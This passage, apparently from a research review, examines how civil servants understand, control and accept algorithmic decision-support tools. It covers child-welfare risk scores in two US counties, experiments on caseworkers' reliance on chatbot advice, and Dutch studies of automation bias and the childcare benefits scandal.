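# Civil Servants and Decision-Support Algorithms: Understanding, Control and Acceptance

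## Decision-support tools in government and the officials who use them

A decision-support algorithm is software that gives an official a score, ranking, category or recommendation. The official still makes the decision and is accountable for it. Governments use such software in child protection, employment services and policing, for example to help decide which reports of abuse deserve a visit or which jobseekers need the most help. Some tools are little more than a points formula, while others are statistical models fitted to hundreds of thousands of old cases.

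Full automation removes the official from the decision. Some agencies' online forms reject incomplete applications before any official sees them, whereas a clerk handling a paper form could have let a homeless applicant leave the address blank. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) write that agencies keep a human involved for legal, reputational and political reasons. They expect this to continue for high-stakes decisions, at least for the foreseeable future. They also point out that most research has tested algorithms as if they replaced the official. Such tests measure how well the software predicts, but not what happens when a caseworker uses the prediction to make a decision about a family.

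The boundary between decision support and automation is less clear than the definitions suggest. An agency can show its staff only a number, add a recommendation, or make the recommendation a default that stands unless someone overturns it. All three count as decision support as long as an official can decide otherwise, but they do not leave the official equally free.

The *end-user* is the official who works with a tool's output. The term excludes the developers, the managers who bought the tool and the citizens whose cases it scores.

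### Frontline officials as policymakers

Many end-users are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called *street-level bureaucrats*, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial *discretion*, or room within the rules to choose between lawful decisions. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) includes teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and health workers in this group. Allegheny County's human services department gives an example of discretion: Pennsylvania law allows a county either to investigate or to dismiss a whole class of reports about children, so an official has to choose (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

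Lipsky argued that the choices frontline officials make are policy. A statute may promise to protect children at risk, but a family's experience depends on whether a caseworker turns up, and thousands of such choices together make up the agency's behavior. On this view, a tool that shifts frontline decisions even slightly in one direction changes public policy without anyone voting on it.

Lipsky gave several reasons not to limit frontline workers' discretion with tighter rules. Frontline situations are too varied for a manual, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also sustains the workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules also does not reliably reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could enforce only parts of them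 and had to choose which.

One of Lipsky's cases shows how officials can defeat a procedure designed to take choice away from them. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, decided that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and that anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the list. Staff who disliked the rule told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and located some files promptly while others stayed lost. Project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office.

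Lipsky traced such behaviour to the structure of the work. Managers want results that match the agency's goals. Frontline staff have more cases than they have time for, so they develop shortcuts, and they defend their autonomy against instructions they consider illegitimate. Lipsky's theory suggests that an overworked caseworker might welcome a decision-support tool's score as a shortcut or resent it as another attempt from above to steer the work.

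### From a phone call to a score between 1 and 20

The clearest example is the risk score that some US child protection agencies use to help decide which reports to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the first tool of this kind in August 2016, according to the county DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Risk models are still spreading. *Report Addendum No.1* (2026), from Los Angeles County's child welfare department (LA DCFS), lists thirteen regional offices that joined a pilot between February and June 2026.

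Call workers in Allegheny County can consult hundreds of pieces of data about the people named in a report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper on the county's decision-support tool, describes how hard it is to use this data systematically in each case. The tool is appealing because it condenses the data into one number.

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, uses a version that Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe in detail in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*. The process starts with a report, often a phone call from a school or the police. A few reports need an immediate response and go straight to a supervisor. Most go to a team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, which meets the following morning. The team has to agree whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator, or "screen out" the report and take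 no further action.

Overnight, software matches the people named in the report with state records and assembles 460 variables about them. Of these, 218 concern public benefits and 155 concern past dealings with child welfare or juvenile justice. The rest cover age and gender, open cases, and the number and roles of the people in the new report. The developers left out another 41 variables related to race.

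A model uses these facts to estimate the probability that the child will be placed outside the home within 24 months. The model is a logistic regression regularised with the lasso. It gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The lasso caps the combined size of the weights, which forces many of them to zero. The resulting formula is shorter, easier to interpret and less likely to reflect chance patterns in old data. The developers fitted the weights to about 155,000 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, each covering one child in one report, and tested the model on about 67,000 more.

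The software then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20, using cut-offs that the developers calculated for the whole region. The 5 percent of children with the lowest predicted risk receive a 1, and the 5 percent with the highest receive a 20. If a report names several children, it receives the highest score among them. Team members see the report's score on a dial, next to a chart of the removal rate for each score.

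The score ranks children by their risk of removal from home, but each extra point does not add the same amount of risk. When Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) collected their data in Douglas County for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. For a similar tool in a larger Colorado county, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report chances of under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20, so the risk more than triples over the last five points. In both counties, even a child with the top score was more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

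Removal is also only a stand-in for harm. Grimon and Mills explain that developers chose it because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. But officials and courts decide on removals, so a model that predicts removals partly predicts their decisions. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this worry about Allegheny's model in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, so they compared the model's scores with hospital records.

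The largest omission is the content of the new report. The Douglas County model takes account of who is named in it, but not what they are alleged to have done. Grimon and Mills describe two cases from staff training in the larger county that show the problem. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The score therefore measures something other than whether the allegation legally warrants an investigation, a mismatch that Haim and Vaithianathan also stress. The second version of Allegheny's model narrows this gap by including the category of the current allegation, such as neglect or physical maltreatment, though the category still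 omits most of the detail in a report, such as what a teacher saw.

Counties also differ in when and how their teams look at the score. In Douglas County, the team reviews the family's history and the new report, makes an initial decision, then looks at the score and decides whether to reconsider. The county tried showing the score first, but some people involved feared that a high number would prevent discussion. In the larger Colorado county, one team member reads the call notes aloud, another looks up the score, and the team then talks until everyone agrees. Neither county's tool gives the score to the investigator who visits the family.

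In the second version of Allegheny's tool, if a report scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or younger, the screen displays a high-risk notice and the default is to investigate. A supervisor can overturn that default but has to document the reason. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen recommends screening out the report. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, 24 percent of reports fall into the first group and 4 percent into the second; for the other 72 percent, staff see the score without a recommendation.

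### Understanding, control and acceptance

Suppose a Douglas County team is discussing a teacher's report that a nine-year-old keeps coming to school in dirty clothes. Earlier reports about the family fill several pages. The team is inclined to screen out the new report because nothing in it appears to meet the legal definition of neglect. A caseworker then opens the score, which is 19.

*Awareness* is whether the team members know that the tool is in use, what data it takes, what it predicts, how it errs and what it leaves out. A caseworker who reads the 19 as a sign that the teacher's account is serious has misunderstood the number, because the tool didn't use the account to calculate it. A caseworker who knows that the number mostly reflects the family's past can ask whether the team has already considered that past.

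*Formal control* is the team's right to make the final decision. Douglas County's team has it, because the county told staff in training that no score obliges them to do anything. *Effective control* is the practical ability to notice a bad output and decide otherwise, which depends on time, knowledge, authority and incentives. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how usable such scores are, found that Colorado screening teams working without the model spent only five to ten minutes on a case. Incentives may also favor agreeing with the score. Douglas County planned for managers to review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to screen out. This review could catch mistakes, but it could also teach a busy team that agreeing with a high score, such as 19, is less trouble than disagreeing, even though the team's formal rights would stay the same. Legal duties of human oversight raise the same difficulty,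 because the law can specify a right to decide much more easily than the conditions officials need to use it.

*Reliance* is the extent to which a decision follows the tool's output, whether or not the output is right. If the team changes its mind and investigates because of the 19, it has relied on the score. If it had already decided to investigate, it has not relied on the score, even though its decision agrees with it. The county's records of scores and outcomes might look the same in both cases. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Overrides are simple to count in Allegheny's high-risk group, where the default is explicit. In Douglas County the tool makes no recommendation, so anyone counting overrides must first decide which scores amount to advice to investigate. A 19 probably does, but it is unclear whether a 12 does.

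People can trust advice too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. A team would show it by investigating because of the score of 19 even though the report describes nothing unlawful, or by not investigating an alarming report because the score was 2. *Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. A team would show it by dismissing the 19 but changing its decision if a colleague who had read the whole file gave the same warning. *Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits a prior belief or stereotype and discounting it when it does not, as when a team believes a 19 for a poor family but dismisses it for a rich one. A single decision is not enough to identify any of these, since a team that rejects a score may be biased against software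 or may have information the model lacks.

*Acceptance* is an end-user's willingness to work with the tool. It differs from being required to use the tool and from following its advice. A caseworker can welcome the tool's score as a check on the team's thinking and still disagree with it.

Any such tool therefore raises three separate questions: whether officials understand it, whether they stay in control of the decision, and whether they accept it. Answering them does not show whether the tool does any good, for instance whether children are safer where teams have the score.

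Any combination of answers is possible. A caseworker may like and trust the score but wrongly believe that it reflects the teacher's phone call. Another may understand the model well and not want to use it, but open it every morning because a manager has said to. Eiermann and colleagues use the term symbolic compliance for a related pattern, in which officials take the required steps with a score but decide as they would have without it. Such a team would read out the 19, type it into the meeting notes and screen out the report as planned. A manager who checked only whether staff had opened the score would not notice the problem.

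## What officials know about how their tools work

Officials can know different things about a tool, from the fact that it is in use to where it fails, and they may know one of these without knowing the others. A caseworker may check a score every morning without knowing which records it is based on.

### The knowledge an official needs to catch an error

Some officials never see the tool's score for the case they are handling. In Allegheny County, neither the investigator who visits a family nor any later caseworker sees it, so it cannot influence their assessment, according to the county's Department of Human Services. Douglas County also decided not to share the score with investigators, after considerable debate, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues. Those who wanted to share it argued that an investigator might find only a trivial allegation, not understand the reason for the visit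 and miss the chance to offer help. An investigator who hasn't seen the score that prompted a visit also cannot question it.

For officials who do see the score, knowing what data it uses probably helps most in a single case. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes an Allegheny report with a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The call screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff sent an investigator. In both cases staff needed a fact about the family and some idea of whether the tool had taken it into account.

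Officials can also misread a score if they don't know what outcome it predicts. An official who thinks "risk" means immediate danger, for example, will misunderstand a score that estimates the chance of a child being removed from home within two years.

Officials can use accuracy figures to judge how much weight scores deserve in general, but not to identify which scores are wrong. When Douglas County's developers scored old reports, they found that staff had investigated 46 percent of the children who would have scored 1. Only 0.3 percent of those investigated children were placed outside the home within two years. A team that knows this has reason to hesitate before investigating a child who scores 1, but it still cannot tell whether a particular child is one of the exceptions.

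Knowing where a tool fails can help officials judge when to question its output. At first, Douglas County's system linked a person to past records only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched. A missing birth date could cut off part of a family's history and distort the score. A caseworker who knew this could have checked for missing dates whenever a score looked too low. The county later added matching rules on the developers' advice.

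The developers also found a possible weakness that no caseworker could have discovered from individual cases. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later fatal or near-fatal incident on file. Among Black children, the ratio was only 1.4. The numbers were small, so the difference could have been due to chance, but Vaithianathan and colleagues advised telling call screeners about it.

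None of this requires the mathematics. A caseworker can spot a missing birth date without knowing what a lasso regression is.

### Douglas County's teams in their own words

The most direct record of what officials know comes from Douglas County, where researchers recorded teams at work instead of interviewing them afterwards. Eiermann and colleagues arranged for the county to film 52 morning screening meetings soon after it introduced the tool in 2019. The 41 usable recordings cover discussions of 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The filming was part of a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the tool's score, so only some of the discussions involved one. Discussions averaged about 12 minutes per report and ranged from one minute to 40.

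Everyone on these teams had attended a mandatory three-hour training session. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that it briefly explained what risk modelling is, how the developers had built this model and how well it predicted, and then showed staff how to look up a score. Much of the session dealt with policy. Trainers stressed that the score summarised a family's history and did not take the new allegation into account. Staff then practised on real reports with the names removed, and a four-week trial run followed.

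The transcripts still show large gaps in understanding. Someone in the room could usually explain what the scores meant, but others said they did not know which records the tool used or did not understand the score. Some admitted they had not read the training materials. One caseworker explained a high score by saying that "there's a lot of risk factors." These were passing remarks, so they cannot show how common the gaps were. It may also be enough for one team member to understand the tool, if the others ask that person about it.

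Staff had particular trouble with scores in the middle of the scale. One team that was unsure whether to investigate a complicated report opened the score, saw an 8 and was still unsure. A caseworker on another report called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen showed the removal rate for every score, but Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone discuss those rates.

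The caseworker's reading of the 12 shows why the rates matter. A 12 means only that the child ranked slightly above the middle for the Denver region. It does not mean that removal is about as likely as not, since most children with even the top score stayed at home. A team could have chosen a removal risk that it considered high enough to justify a visit and compared the rate for each score with it. Without such a threshold, staff had to turn a 20-point scale into a yes-or-no decision, with no clear answer for scores in the middle. Alternatively, they may have understood the rates well enough and found the differences between middle scores too small to matter.

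Teams sometimes guessed the score before opening it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8 and a colleague guessed 15. After hearing that the family did not have much history, the caseworker decided to "stick with 8." Staff consistently expected families with long records to score high and those without records to score low.

When the score matched the team's decision, the team noted the agreement and moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a matching score, so if the team and the model had both missed something, nobody would have looked for it. Staff examined the tool closely only when they disagreed with it, and then mostly to explain why it was wrong.

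### Staff theories and the actual model

Those explanations fell into three groups. Staff thought the model relied too heavily on history, gave too much or too little weight to particular risk factors, or lacked context. The developers' list of variables shows whether the model could have used a given fact, but it does not include the weights, so it cannot show how much each fact mattered.

Staff were mostly right that the score reflected a family's history. A recent divorce or a new injury described in the latest report could not raise it. But staff were often wrong about which history counted. Their meetings opened with a review of past records, including the parents' court records, and they assumed that the model used those too, but it did not use parents' criminal records. One caseworker thought that a score was low because the only thing on file was a single drunk-driving charge, but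 the charge had not affected it. Another, discussing a child hurt in a fight with the mother, said that the score would have been a 1 without the family's criminal history. The injury had indeed not affected the score, but the caseworker was wrong about what had raised it.

Staff also underestimated how much detail the model used about a family's history. One team dismissed a score of 19 because the family's troubles were old and the agency had already investigated them. But the model's variables included separate counts of reports from the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and distinguished investigated reports from uninvestigated ones. The largest group of variables concerned public benefits, which no staff member mentions in the remarks that Eiermann and colleagues quote.

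Staff also suspected, on a weaker basis, that the model was especially sensitive to alcohol abuse, sexual abuse and young children. Age was among the variables. The model also used the types of past reports, so an earlier allegation of sexual abuse could have affected the score, but a new one could not because the model did not use the new report. In one case, staff attributed a high score to the parents' drinking and complained that the tool had not accounted for their two weeks of sobriety, but both were in the new report. Two other teams thought that any report involving a child's death ought to score high, and one caseworker said that the tool must have a problem if it did not. But if the death appeared only in the new report, a low score would have been the expected result of the design.

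The theory about missing context was the most accurate. The model had no information about whether a caller was trustworthy, which parent a child slept with or whether a family was getting counselling. Staff justified four decisions not to investigate by saying that a social worker was already involved or that a parent had already been referred for help with substance abuse. The model had some of this information because it counted open child welfare cases, but it counted them as a sign of future removal rather than as a reason not to open another investigation.

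Even a correct theory of how the tool works does not show that the team was right and the score wrong. A team that knows the score leaves out the new allegation has good reason to weigh the two together, but not to assume that the missing information would have lowered the score. Staff raised the tool's flaws only when the score differed from their own judgement. This resembles selective adherence, although the transcripts do not show whether their prior views rested on stereotypes or on sound knowledge of the case.

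### Whether the scores changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In the first, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was uncomfortable with that decision, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed combining the two reports.

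To support their reading of the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues ran a logistic regression of the decision to investigate on the score. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which they took as confirmation that scores did not lead staff to reconsider, except in isolated instances.

The regression cannot support that much, because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable association in either direction. The coefficient of −0.02 means that each extra point on the scale multiplies the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is almost no change, but the standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.06. Over the 19 points between the lowest and highest scores, the top-scoring reports could have had anything from about a sixth to three times the odds of the bottom-scoring ones.

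Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that the tool has no effect, because the regression measures whether scores and decisions are associated, not whether seeing the score changes the decision. Suppose that teams without the tool would investigate 60 percent of low-scoring reports and 40 percent of high-scoring ones, perhaps because many high-scoring families already have an open case. If seeing the score raised the second figure to 60 percent, the regression would find no association, even though the tool had changed one in five decisions about high-scoring reports. Scores and decisions could also be closely associated even if nobody looked at the score, because both depend on a family's history.

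Judging the score's effect on decisions requires a comparison with teams that did not have it. The county's randomised trial made this comparison, and Eiermann and colleagues cite it as finding that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. This effect is in the same direction as the two changed decisions.

The transcripts are better evidence than the regression because they show teams reaching a decision, opening the score and usually keeping the decision. But they would not capture any earlier influence. A team that expects a score of 19 may start leaning towards an investigation before opening it. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score, which suggests that the score could matter even to people who were not convinced by it. The recordings also come from one county when the tool was new, and the staff knew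 that researchers were watching.

### Allegheny County's staff work it out for themselves

Allegheny's staff had been using their tool for about five years when Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there. Several remembered a brief lesson years earlier on how to run the tool and view a score. Few recalled anyone telling them which facts the model used or how it weighted them, and one call screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

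The county had published detailed documentation of the model online but told its own staff little about it, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood the inputs would adjust them to get the score they wanted. So the staff experimented by betting on scores, as their counterparts in Douglas County did, and talking over the surprising ones. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the results.

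Kawakami and colleagues checked the resulting beliefs against the model's documentation:

| Staff belief | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| More past reports mean a higher score | Correct |
| More contact with public services means a higher score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raised the score slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
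| More people on the report mean a higher score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered the score |
| Younger victims mean a higher score | Largely correct |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Incorrect: the model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

The staff were usually right about which direction a factor moved the score, and their mistakes were the kind one would expect from trial and error. Adding a father to a report, for example, raises the number of parents by one and also brings in his history, so a worker who compares the scores before and after cannot tell which of these made the difference. Staff also could not tell from experience when the developers had changed the model, and some still blamed welfare records that it no longer used. Other results made no sense to them. One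 supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. Such episodes led some staff to think the tool was unreliable.

Secrecy did not clearly prevent manipulation either. One worker believed, correctly, that the type of allegation affected the score, and was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they would raise it unfairly. This is close to the behaviour the county had wanted to prevent, and it came from the worker's own theory of how the tool worked.

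Staff knew more about the outcome the score predicted. Some call screeners knew that it predicted removal within two years, and one objected that the agency's involvement was bound to increase that risk, since only the agency could remove a child. However, they lacked guidance on using the prediction. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), which builds on the same interviews, reports that workers were unsure how to combine a long-term risk with their own judgement of a child's immediate safety. Like the Douglas County teams, they generally disregarded middle scores, from about 10 to 14.

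Allegheny's staff understood the model poorly, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had already found, from the county's records, that they could often detect and override erroneous scores. Kawakami and colleagues' observations suggest that they did so mainly by knowing things about the family that the tool did not include, such as that two parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other. Such knowledge helps when the missing fact comes up in a phone call, but it helps less with a faulty record match, which the caller's account would not reveal.

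Staff could also be wrong about their own use of the score. One call screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same person switch from screening out a report to screening it in after seeing a high score. They would have missed this if they had only interviewed staff, which is a reason for caution about studies based only on interviews.

### Other services, and whether training helps

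There is less research elsewhere. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 people in two US county agencies and tested their findings in focus groups with 39. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as extra information, but practitioners said limited understanding of it was one barrier to using it well. In employment services, *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of a Swedish tool for assessing jobseekers, found only a few earlier works on whether such tools can be explained.

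Rajiv (2023) interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and actual or potential users in two national agencies in the Netherlands for *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*. The three groups needed different kinds of explanation, so an account of the model that satisfies a data scientist may not help the person who has to decide a case.

Recent surveys of officials are larger but less specific. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey of UK staff in health, education, social care and the emergency services, found low awareness of guidance on appropriate use and confusion about who was responsible for oversight. In New Zealand, a third of those who answered the Public Service Commission's 2025 census had used AI for work, and the NZ Herald reported a survey in which only 12 percent of public servants had been trained to use it. These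 figures cover AI in general, including chatbots that staff tried on their own initiative. They suggest that more officials have used AI than have been trained to use it, but they do not show whether an official who receives a risk score knows what it predicts.

It is still unclear whether training would close the gap, because none of these studies compares trained and untrained officials using the same tool. Douglas County's trainers stressed that the score was not based on the new allegation, and its staff often cited that point correctly. Allegheny's staff, who had no such training, disagreed about whether allegations counted. This suggests that a short session can get one simple message across. However, Douglas County's staff still assumed that the model used criminal records, even though they had heard what it did use. The comparison between the counties is also rough, because their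 tools and the research methods differed, so training may not explain the contrast.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the tool's scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The newer workers may have trusted the scores more or had less judgement of their own to weigh against them, so their closer agreement does not show that they understood the tool better.

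Officials also have little professional reason to learn how their tools work. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months in a midwestern US child welfare agency that used four algorithms. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), their paper, notes that public employees are learning to interpret algorithmic output, but that these new skills do not yet count as professional expertise.

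Several of Allegheny's workers wanted to know which people and facts had contributed most to a score. Some wanted to change one fact at a time and see the result, as they were already doing unofficially. Experiments have tested whether on-screen explanations of this kind improve decisions, and the results depend on the design.

About three months before the launch, Douglas County also had staff make decisions on recent reports, then look at the score and discuss whether to change their minds. Staff then learned what the original team had decided and what had happened to the family in the following months. They rarely find out what happened to the family in everyday work, because a team that screens out a report may hear of the family again only if someone makes another report. Without that information, staff can learn to predict the score, as both counties' guessing games show, but they can't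 learn how often it is right.

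## Experiments on when officials follow a recommendation

Eiermann and colleagues found that Douglas County's teams kept most of their decisions after opening the score, but the recordings do not show which scores should have changed a decision. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can write the case, choose whether the advice is right, and withhold it from some participants at random.

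### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the *adherence rate*, the share of decisions that match the advice. If a tool advises investigating 50 reports and officials investigate 40 of them, the rate is 80 percent and the other 10 decisions are overrides. But if a comparison group without the tool investigates 35 of the same reports, the advice adds only five investigations.

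When the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves a person's judgement. They ask for an initial judgement, show the advice and then ask again:

weight on advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a caseworker expects a jobseeker to be out of work for 120 days. The tool predicts 200 days, and the caseworker's final estimate is 140. The weight is (140 − 120) / (200 − 120) = 20 / 80 = 0.25, so the caseworker moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means the caseworker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the caseworker adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the initial judgement, because the denominator is zero.

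Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. A weight of 0.25 would be too low for an excellent tool and too high for a useless one. To judge whether people rely on advice when they should, researchers need to know the right answer and sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether people followed it.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for such a table. The researchers tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Their work is similar to that of many officials, but they do not decide who receives benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they knew which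 were wrong. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

| | Answer follows the advice | Answer departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: 73% | Under-reliance: 27% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: at most 81.5% | Rejection of bad advice: at least 18.5% |

The figures for wrong advice are only limits because each question had four or five options, so a caseworker could reject the wrong suggestion and still pick another wrong answer.

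Even this table needs a baseline. The control group answered 38 percent of the same questions correctly, so many of the caseworkers who "followed" right advice would have chosen that answer anyway. Recording each person's initial answer helps to separate influence from coincidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and describe two measures that use initial answers:

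- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which a person starts with a wrong answer and receives right advice. It measures how often the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which a person starts with a right answer and receives wrong advice. It measures how often the person keeps the right answer.

Both measures exclude cases in which the advice matches the initial answer, because agreement in those cases is not evidence of influence. However, asking for an initial answer can alter the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because people who have committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it.

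### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

The Los Angeles caseworkers sometimes followed wrong suggestions and sometimes failed to follow correct ones. On the easiest questions, the control group was right 75 percent of the time, but caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right only about 30 percent of the time. Many of them must have given up an answer that they would have found on their own. On the hardest questions, correct suggestions raised accuracy from 22 to 68 percent, but almost a third of the answers were still wrong even though the caseworkers had been shown the correct one.

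The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Gosciak and colleagues varied the chatbots' accuracy from 53 to 100 percent, but the correlation between a chatbot's actual accuracy and the caseworkers' estimate of it was only 0.04. Caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Those who had agreed more often with earlier suggestions were also more likely to agree with the next one. The caseworkers seem to have had a general tendency to agree or disagree, largely regardless of the quality of the advice.

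Accepting every suggestion would still have produced better scores on average than working without a chatbot. The control group scored 49 percent over the whole test, slightly below the accuracy of even the worst chatbot. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were at least 96 percent accurate, averaged 76 percent and would have done better by copying every suggestion. An agency that looked only at average accuracy would see a clear success and miss that the tool led some caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly alone.

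The test was deliberately hard. Its questions reflected errors that trained government staff make, and only 4 percent of participants were very familiar with the material. Officials who specialise in one programme might catch more mistakes.

### Advice from an algorithm and from a human expert

The Los Angeles experiment cannot show whether caseworkers followed bad suggestions because the suggestions came from software. They might have followed a confident colleague just as readily. To test this, researchers need to give people the same advice and vary only its apparent source.

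*Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports such an experiment in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about the employment of school teachers. They saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. If people defer to software in particular, they should follow the prediction more often when it comes from an algorithm.

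Three experiments found no evidence of automation bias. The first had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

These results are less reassuring than they may sound, because the comparison measures extra deference to an algorithm, not total deference. If most people had followed a doubtful prediction from either source, the experiment would have found no difference, yet an official who did the same at work would be a poor safeguard against a faulty tool. The experiment also showed the conflicting evidence on the same screen as the prediction, whereas in many real cases officials would have to look for it.

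The second experiment also tested selective adherence by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. This effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice either. Participants seem to have used advice from either source to support a prejudice, so the problem is not specific to software, although software can produce such advice for every case an agency handles.

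The evidence for selective adherence is fairly weak. It rests on a one-sided p-value of .042, meaning the researchers tested for an effect only in the predicted direction. That is defensible if they predicted the direction in advance, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about .084, above the usual threshold of .05.

The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a national scandal had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms.

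### The childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of minor errors such as a missing signature. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes.

From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an application's risk score. Staff did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they had no simple way to notice that nationality had contributed. The algorithm was one cause of the affair, but the harsh repayment demands came from the law and the authority's interpretation of it. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

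Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran their experiment with civil servants shortly afterwards. Officials who had just followed this news would plausibly hesitate before acting on a negative prediction about a teacher from a minority. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the earlier participants were members of the general public rather than civil servants. Civil servants may have been less inclined to selective adherence even before the scandal, perhaps because of their training or the kind of people who choose the job, and nobody had given them the same test then.

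Officials may also have learned which answer looked acceptable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possibility, known as social desirability bias. A civil servant who answers carefully in a survey about teachers might still act on a stereotype when handling a pile of benefit claims. They also examined participants' familiarity with algorithms, but this is a poor measure of the scandal's influence, because someone can know a lot about algorithms without having followed the news, or the reverse.

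The difference between the two experiments could also be due to chance. One result just below a significance threshold and another above it do not show that the public and civil servants behave differently. Showing that would require a direct test of the difference between the two groups.

In a survey experiment in May and June 2021, a few months after the government resigned over the scandal, Dutch police officers still put more trust in advice that fitted their own judgement. The scandal had therefore not made this group wary in general of advice that matched their own views. It may still have made officials more careful about ethnicity, which the experiment did not test.

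### Police officers and advice that confirms their judgement

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave police officers short descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose which of two locations to go to to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended a location.

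The researchers randomly varied whether the recommended location fitted officers' professional judgement and whether the system explained its recommendation, which produced four versions of each case. They had interviewed officers to find out which location they would usually favour. Cash machine robbers, for instance, tend to escape by motorway in fast cars, so the location near the motorway fitted officers' judgement. The explanation given for recommending it was that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

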